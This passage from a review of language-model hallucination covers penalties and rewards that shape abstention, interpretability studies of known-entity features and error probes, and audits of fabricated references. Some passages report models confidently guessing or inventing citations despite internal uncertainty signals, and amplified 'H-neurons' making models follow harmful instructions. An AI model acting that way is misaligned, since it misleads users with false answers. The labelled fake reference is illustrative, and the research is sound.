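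Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests, rather than separate tests of hallucination, to tell the model what the penalty is. When models aren't told, which one scores best depends on the size of the penalty, as with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. A model that is told can adjust how often it abstains, so a single model can score best at every penalty.

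A model that follows this rule perfectly may still hallucinate. If it answers whenever it is more than 90% sure, up to a tenth of its answers may be wrong.

In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the penalty changes which method looks best. They used SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to test a simple check against hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Each cell gives the result without the check and then with it. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

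| Model | Correct, no penalty stated | Wrong, no penalty stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removes many wrong answers but lowers accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raises every model's score. It also slightly raises accuracy when the models are told to guess, but then they pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so this result doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

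Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that does well with explicit penalties may still misjudge how much an error matters in an ordinary conversation.

### Does the reward cause the guessing?

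*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token, so rewards can change only the style of its output. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training can make it more or less probable. An experiment can settle whether rewards do this.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran such an experiment, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their reinforcement learning method samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. They compared two rewards:

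- The binary reward gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to everything else. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from it. If the group also contains a correct answer, abstaining becomes less probable. Training can therefore only discourage abstention.
- The ternary reward gives +1 to a correct answer, 0 to an abstention and −1 to a wrong answer. Abstaining now beats a wrong answer but loses to a correct one.

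The table shows Llama's average results on four tests without search or documents. Two of the methods train the model to reproduce example answers and use no reward.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Examples with the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
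| The same, but "I don't know" where the model never succeeds | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

The binary and ternary models had the same architecture and training questions and differed only in the reward, yet the binary model never abstained, while the ternary model abstained on nearly half the questions. This is strong evidence that rewards can produce or prevent guessing. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial models comes from rewards, because companies use many different ones. Some are based on the judgments of human raters, who often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*.

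Other evidence suggests that training can lead models to guess even without a reward. In the study by Naboulsi, fabricated citations rose steeply between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, then levelled off. Instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting the data, that the rise would be steepest for questions about real but obscure works, where fabrication seemed most likely, but it was not. The comparison with base models has a weakness, because they rarely cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the finished version.

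### Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which it learns to imitate. This can teach the model to guess if the examples contain facts it lacks. Suppose they include the historical society's founding year, which the model has never seen. The model could learn that year, but it could also learn, more generally, to answer such questions with a specific year whether or not it has one stored.

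The results of Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. Fine-tuning Llama on correct answers raised its wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%, eliminated abstention and lowered its accuracy. For Qwen, wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 78.7%. The harm was much smaller when the models had retrieved documents to answer from. Llama's wrong answers then rose from 54.1% to 58.9%, and its accuracy also rose, from 37.7% to 41.1%. With documents, the examples mostly teach a model to find the answer in the text provided, a habit it can safely apply to new questions.

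Miao and Kearns describe two earlier studies with similar results. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that hallucination rises roughly in proportion to the new facts they learn. Kang and colleagues (2023) found that hallucination rises almost linearly as test questions become less familiar to the model. Kalai and colleagues note that in the study by Gekhman and colleagues, the hallucination rate could fall at first and rise only later. Stopping the training early may therefore limit the harm.

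On this evidence, fine-tuning a local model on an archive's records to answer questions about them could make the model more likely to invent records, and giving it the relevant documents to read is safer.

### What training for abstention costs

One way to teach abstention is to find out which questions a model can't answer. In R-Tuning, the last method in the table, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none was correct, they replaced the answer in the example with "I don't know". Wrong answers fell to 33.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 32.1% to 19.9%. Abstention also spread to school mathematics. A model trained this way abstained on 91% of the problems in the GSM8K test, although the original model had solved 83% of them.

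The ternary reward reduced accuracy much less. It cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, to 84.6%. Comparison with the original model understates the loss, however, because training with the binary reward raised correct answers to 36.7%. Compared with the binary-reward model, the ternary model gives 5.7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and 42.8 fewer wrong ones, or about seven and a half fewer wrong answers for each correct one lost.

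Qwen lost more accuracy. Its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, compared with 28.6% correct under the binary reward, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Developers can adjust this exchange through the reward for abstaining. With +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, an answer with a probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 on average. If abstaining earns *r*, answering is better when *q* is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on CRAG, a set of factual questions, this time with retrieved documents:

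| Reward for abstaining | Answer if more than | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% sure | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% sure | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removes 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with about one correct answer. Raising it again removes only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with 6.1 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm.

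Other studies also found that training can reduce errors with a moderate loss of correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that doesn't treat expressing uncertainty as an error. After training, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about well-known and obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, and the model mostly abstained on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

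The ternary reward can also fail. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain too much early in training. Many groups of sampled answers contain only errors and abstentions, and each such group makes abstaining more likely. Eventually every answer in a group is an abstention, so all the scores are equal and the model stops learning and can't recover. Wei and colleagues saw no such collapse, because groups that contained a correct answer made abstaining less likely again. This suggests that the outcome depends on how often the model gets the training questions right, and that a small model trained on very hard questions would be most at risk.

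These are mostly small models answering questions with short, checkable answers, so the numbers may not apply to large hosted models or to long texts. Other methods need no further training and can be used with a model already on someone's laptop. *I-CALM* (2026) encourages a model to abstain according to its confidence while leaving its parameters unchanged. It deals with answerable questions whose answers the model may not know. Much of the earlier work on abstention used unanswerable questions, and learning to detect those doesn't necessarily teach a model to recognize when it lacks a fact.

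## What happens inside a model when it recalls or invents

A model can abstain at the right moments only if something inside it differs between facts it has stored and facts it lacks. Researchers look for that difference in the hidden state, a long list of numbers the model computes for each token as it reads a question. Each layer of the network adds to these numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process what is already there. Anyone with an open-weight model can read the numbers, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

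### From a name to an attribute

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues traced factual associations to particular feed-forward layers and built a method for editing single facts on that basis, as Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, recount. A year later, Mor Geva and colleagues followed facts through the whole network in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sum up the route in three steps, using the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of":

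1. Early layers combine the words of the name at its last token and add attributes that the model associates with Obama.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Upper layers pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for, "Honolulu".

A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so the model assembles attributes of Obama before it processes the words that specify which one to give.

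In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar route in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They ran a model on one prompt with a name it could recall facts about and another with a name it couldn't. Then they copied hidden states from the first run into the second, one at a time. If a copied state brings back the first run's answer, that state carries the fact.

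Later work has weakened the claim about where models store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. Some researchers proposed that single "knowledge neurons" store particular facts. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) notes later doubts about whether changing those neurons affects a stored fact or something more diffuse.

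### Features for known and unknown names

When a name is unknown, recall can fail at the first step because the model has few attributes to add. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking the Gemma models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They excluded the rest.

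They then used a sparse autoencoder, a program that rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature is active when it contributes to the sum. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, for all four kinds of name. One was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

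To find out whether these features affect the answer, the researchers changed them while the chat version of Gemma answered 100 questions about unknown names:

- Raising the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly every question.
- Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.
- Raising the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model then made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

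The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the unknown-name feature also made later attention layers take less information from the name, even for known names. The feature can therefore block the second step of recall as well as prompt a refusal.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response, "I don't know".

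### The default refusal

In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a similar study of one of its hosted models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features, traced how the features raise or lower one another's activity, and tested the results by changing features in Haiku itself.

One test used an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant what sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

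A group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features that are active in any conversation with the assistant switch this group on, so refusal is the default. When the question is about a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". Switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual values to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

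The same circuit can explain a wrong reference. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku eventually declined. Haiku had declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors.

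In the Karpathy case, the familiar name seems to have led the model to answer without knowledge of the person's papers. This could plausibly explain many wrong references, but the study can't show how many. The researchers' method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

### Missing facts and missing warnings

The Karpathy answer doesn't prove that Haiku lacks information about Karpathy's papers. Calderon and colleagues found that large models store many facts that they can't recall from a bare question. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, found that models often answer wrongly even though they hold the right answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that classifiers that read a model's hidden states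 picked the right option more often than the model did.

Whether the model has a warning signal is a separate question. Haiku had a warning for Batkin and abstained, but Karpathy's familiar name largely suppressed the warning. A model could also have a warning and answer anyway. Testing for this means checking, on questions the model answered, whether its hidden states before it answered differed between right and wrong answers.

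### Predicting an error before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state *h* at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything, and then graded the answer. They averaged the hidden states for questions with correct answers (*μ*₁) and for the rest (*μ*₀), and drew a direction between the two averages, *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

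score = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / |*w*|

Here *μ* is the midpoint between the averages. A positive score means that the hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right scores higher than one it gets wrong. Random scores would give 0.5. The researchers trained the probe only on trivia and compared it with a predictor that used only the question's text, and with the confidence the model stated when asked.

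| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

In the other five models, the text-only predictor slightly beat the probe on trivia. Some questions are hard for most models, and their text is enough to identify them. But on birth years, cities and medals, the probe beat the text-only predictor in 17 of 18 comparisons across the six models, so it must pick up something about the particular model. Training the probe on 160 graded questions was enough for robust results.

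The models sometimes replied "I don't know" without being told to. Those questions had the lowest scores, even lower than the ones the models answered wrongly. This suggests that the models abstain only when the warning is very strong, and often answer despite a weaker one.

Ferrando and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they excluded every question the model refused to answer. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a single feature still distinguished questions the model would get wrong from those it would get right, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

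There is good evidence that models sometimes have an internal signal that an answer may be wrong and give the answer anyway, but the signal is unreliable. An AUROC of 0.83 means that, given one correct and one wrong answer, the probe ranks them in the wrong order about one time in six. In Mistral 7B, one of the highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892, ten years late. Probes are also trained on graded answers to predict errors from hidden states, so their success shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not that it affects whether the model answers.

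A model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore proposes that a probe predict the probability of a wrong answer across all the responses the model might write.

#### Warnings during a long answer

A probe can also read the hidden states while the model writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels token by token.

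For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. With false alarms on 10% of the supported items, the probe caught about 70% of the unsupported ones. The labels limit how precise these figures can be. In a test with planted errors, the labelling system missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

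The researchers also used a probe to make Llama abstain from some SimpleQA questions. Without it, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

### Errors that look like recall

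Some errors are hard to detect. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association, since the two names often appear together. Cheang and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states differ between such errors and errors about people who rarely appear in its training data.

They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts, and it completed 8,787 of them wrongly. For each error, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the name. This applied to 1,406 errors, or 16%. They then tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers:

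| What the detector used | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states did, even though they don't measure the state of the model. Much of what a probe detects therefore seems to be familiarity. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, and little about whether the result is true. In a small example from an Effective Altruism Forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, Gemma was working in Arabic and confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and the known-entity features operated on this wrong fact too.

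The answer's probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, so watching token probabilities would give someone running a model locally little help in spotting them. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. Among the most-visited names, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, compared with 1% and 94% among the least-visited.

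Because the researchers sorted errors by how much they depended on attention to the name, associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. This affects the other three rows less. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. Both models are small, and the prompts required only short completions.

Training a model to abstain has the same limit. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new unassociated errors, but when they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new associated errors.

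### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal in single neurons, the smallest units of the feed-forward layers. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. Then they measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote its answer, and trained a classifier that had to use as few neurons as possible.

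A classifier using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons identified hallucinations on new trivia questions with 70–84% accuracy, depending on the model. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56–68%. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance.

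The classifiers also worked on the base models, so the signal appears during pretraining. This is compatible with Naboulsi's finding that fabricated citations rise steeply after post-training, because post-training can change what a model does without creating the signal.

It is less clear that these neurons cause hallucinations. When Gao and colleagues amplified them, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objection and follow harmful instructions. The researchers call this over-compliance and see hallucination as one form of it. But these experiments measured compliance, not how often the models got ordinary facts wrong.

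Vaddi and Vaddi measured wrong answers in three models. Switching the neurons off changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and tripling their activity had no larger effect. Cavus and colleagues found a small effect in Gemma 3 4B, but suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas one might expect it to rise if the neurons caused false answers. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so extra refusals could explain part of the drop. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons.

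The selection is also somewhat arbitrary. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 of these neurons, and the classifiers selected between 4 and 10 for each set of questions. Of the 22 neurons Cavus and colleagues examined, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier did not select, and none was selected for all three sets. The selected neurons are better understood as a sample from a widespread signal than as the place where hallucination happens.

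### New topics and other models

Vaddi and Vaddi trained neuron classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on, but only 0.56 on the others, barely better than chance. One classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, which means it ranked examples wrongly more often than rightly.

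This overstates the problem for factual recall, because the tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgments and spotting vulnerable code, where a wrong answer often isn't a failure to recall a fact. Signals carry over better between sets of factual questions. In the tests by Cavus and colleagues, a classifier trained on trivia reached 0.87 on biomedical questions, though one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.63 on trivia. *ICR Probe* (2025), which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, reports at least 0.66 on every set of questions it was not trained on.

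The timing of a probe can also matter in mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied probes before the model answered, and these failed on school mathematics. Obeso and colleagues used probes that read the solution as the model wrote it, and these reached about 0.87 on a different mathematics test. Probes applied before the answer may miss errors that arise only in the working.

Detectors seem to transfer better to another model's text than to its hidden states. In *CHORD* (2026), three standard detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but fell to nearly chance level on the hidden states of another, although all three models tested were of similar size. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe's AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on another model's answers, but they ran those answers through the probe's own model and applied the probe to that model's hidden states. The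 probe was therefore using what its own model had stored about the names in the answers, and probes on larger models did better.

A second model can help check the answers of a hosted model whose hidden states are private. But the second model relies on its own memory, so a small local model may treat a real but obscure paper as invented.

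## How references are fabricated, and how often

A reference packs half a dozen facts into two lines, and all of them have to belong to the same work. Asked for research on welded steel connections, a language model might produce this:

> Zhang, L. and Kowalski, P. (2021). Machine learning for fatigue life prediction in welded steel connections: a review. *Engineering Structures*, 241, 118406. DOI 10.1016/j.engstruct.2021.118406

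No such article exists. The last item is a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that publishers assign to each article.

### One false reference, part by part

| Part | Why a model can predict it |
|---|---|
| Zhang, Kowalski | Many engineering papers have authors with these surnames. |
| 2021 | A few recent years cover most papers on machine learning in engineering. |
| The title | "Machine learning for", "fatigue life prediction" and "a review" occur in a great many titles, and the rest repeats the request. |
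| *Engineering Structures* | It is a real journal that publishes on this subject. |
| 241, 118406 | The journal's volume and article numbers have this form. |
| The DOI | 10.1016 is the prefix of the publisher Elsevier, "engstruct" stands for the journal, and the rest repeats the year and the article number. |

A model can learn each of these patterns from thousands of papers without remembering any single paper. But no pattern determines which parts belong together. Suppose a topic has 200 plausible first authors, 20 journals and 10 years, or 40,000 combinations. If 1,000 papers exist on the topic, a random combination matches one of them at most 2.5% of the time, and the title and co-authors would still have to match. The article number is even harder to get right, because the model can't work out its six digits from the rest of the reference and has to remember them.

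The model also writes the parts of a reference in order. If it has written "Zhang, L. and Kowalski, P. (2021)" and no such pair published anything that year, any title it adds will be wrong. A plausible title is still a probable continuation, so the model writes one.

If models assemble references in this way, they should seldom invent the same one twice. Topaz and colleagues have some evidence on this. They gave 26 models 69 biomedical passages, each with one reference removed. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. The models rarely reproduced it, and their titles had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. (This is also why agreement between models can serve as a filter.)

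### Fabricated, blended or corrupted

The welded-steel reference is a full fabrication, even though its journal is real. In a blend, the main parts come from different real works. The reference that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for Andrej Karpathy was a blend, because Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks".

Readers can correct a corrupted reference, such as one to the ImageNet paper with the right authors but the wrong year, by searching for the paper. They can't correct a full fabrication this way because the paper doesn't exist.

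Studies draw these lines in different places. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scores each reference against its closest match in three databases, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. A score of 80 or more counts as confirmed. Topaz and colleagues judge fabrication by the title alone, and Naboulsi by which work the details identify, so a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated. Applied to three versions of the ImageNet reference, these rules give different verdicts:

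| Version | Naser | Topaz and colleagues | Naboulsi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right title and authors, wrong year | Confirmed (80) | Not fabricated | Real |
| Right title and year, Karpathy as the author | Confirmed (80) | Not fabricated | Fabricated |
| "ImageNet Recognition with Very Deep Convolutional Networks", right authors and year | Not confirmed (73) | Fabricated | Unclear |

Naser's score accepts a famous paper cited with the wrong author but rejects a reference whose only error is a garbled title. Two studies that score references differently could therefore report quite different fabrication rates for the same list.

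### Early figures and obscure topics

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%, as Naser recounts. The real references had errors too. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that 94–97% of the titles of these references were right, but the volume, issue or page numbers were wrong in 34% of GPT-3.5's real references and 13% of GPT-4's. Both models are obsolete, but numbers that follow no pattern, such as page numbers, are still among the parts of a reference that models most often get wrong.

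Models fabricate references more often on less familiar topics. Naser describes an experiment by Jake Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28–29% on lesser-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study that found a correlation of 0.75 between the accuracy of a reference and the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Both results agree with Smith and colleagues' formula, in which quality rises with the number of works on a topic.

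### Ten models and 69,557 citations

Naser asked ten models without search access for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. Naser told them to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. A program looked up 69,557 citations and could not confirm 29,028 of them (41.7%).

| Model | Not confirmed (score under 80) | No likely match (score under 65) |
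|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 to be real. Most of the unconfirmed citations score in this range, so they are probably corrupted references rather than invented ones.

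Naser classes only 6% of the unconfirmed citations as outright fabrications, meaning they score below 30. That figure is surely too low, because a matching year alone earns 20 points and a title made of stock phrases shares words with many real titles. The welded-steel reference could easily score over 30 and be classed as a distorted version of a real paper.

#### Recent and seminal papers

All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent advances, from 2020 to 2025, than for the most important, or "seminal", papers on a topic. Naser reports that 74.1% of the references were unconfirmed for recent advances, compared with 55.0% for seminal papers. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions in training text, and some may have appeared after training ended.

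These two rates cannot average out to 41.7%, so the total must include other citations with a much lower rate. Naser gives no denominators, but the study's design suggests that those citations came from prompts in which the models had to choose five papers from a list of candidates. The count of 69,557 covers the responses to all the prompts, including these.

If about 65% of the citations from memory were unconfirmed and nearly all those from the lists were confirmed, about 45,000 citations came from memory and 24,500 from the lists. With roughly 6,060 answers of each kind, that is about seven citations per answer from memory and four per answer from a list, close to the eight and five the prompts asked for.

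If this reconstruction is right, the rates in the table understate how often the models fail at recall, because every model got credit for copying from a list. About 27% of the citations from memory would have no likely match even at the looser threshold. The 19-point gap between recent and seminal papers would also apply only to answers from memory.

#### Differences between fields and models

The unconfirmed rate was lowest for AI and language processing, at 26.6%, and highest for structural engineering, at 50.1%. According to Naser, this is because AI researchers put much of their work online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so less of their work gets into training text.

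Newer models were not always better. The rate fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between Anthropic's two Haiku models. Open-weight and proprietary models had almost the same average rates, at 41.3% and 42.3%. Naser left out the largest models and those that specialise in reasoning, so the audit covers the cheaper end of the market.

### Do models fabricate references only on request?

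Naser also asked each model to explain the same topics without giving references. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that fabrication is "prompt-induced" rather than intrinsic to the models.

The test can't support that conclusion because its instructions and its question both banned citing specific papers, authors or references. The result shows that models obey such a ban, but a fair test would not have mentioned references.

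While collecting training data, Son, Yi and colleagues (*ResearchMath-14K*, 2026) gave 500 research-level mathematics problems, most of them unsolved, to an open-weight Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Although the task was to solve the problems, 38% of the responses cited works that appeared not to exist. The share fell to 7% when a longer prompt told the model to make a real attempt and point out any steps it could not resolve. Claude Opus 5 labelled the responses, so the percentages are approximate, but labelling errors are very unlikely to account for the whole 38%.

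Models fabricate citations much more often when the prompt asks for references. Naboulsi put the same questions to the same models with different instructions and counted the answers with at least one fabricated citation. Among post-trained models, the share was 34% with no added instruction and 74% when the prompt asked for at least two academic citations. Longer answers have room for more citations, so Naboulsi also asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The share was then about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

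Many of Naboulsi's questions ask for a particular work, so the 34% is not a rate for ordinary conversation. The wording of a request also matters. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers that cited anything fell from 68% to 32%. A user may also ask for "at least eight papers" when the model can recall only three.

### Newer models without search

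Most of the models in Naser's audit have successors. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released up to May 2026, asking for the one reference missing from each biomedical passage. As in Naser's audit, the models had no access to search. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses were fabrications. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabrications and 31.8% were correct in every field the researchers checked.

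Finding a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be separate abilities:

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Right authors, among those | Correct in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined about half of the requests. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated.

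Small models did very badly. Mistral's Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its references and never gave a real paper with a working identifier. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave one in 0.9% of its responses, compared with 12.9% for the 235-billion-parameter version. A biomedical reference from a model of this size, run on a laptop with no documents or search, is probably false. The problem is size rather than open weights, since the much larger open-weight DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of its references, a lower rate than 10 of the 15 proprietary models.

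These tests predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Those models recall more facts or abstain more often, so they probably fabricate fewer references.

### References from models with search

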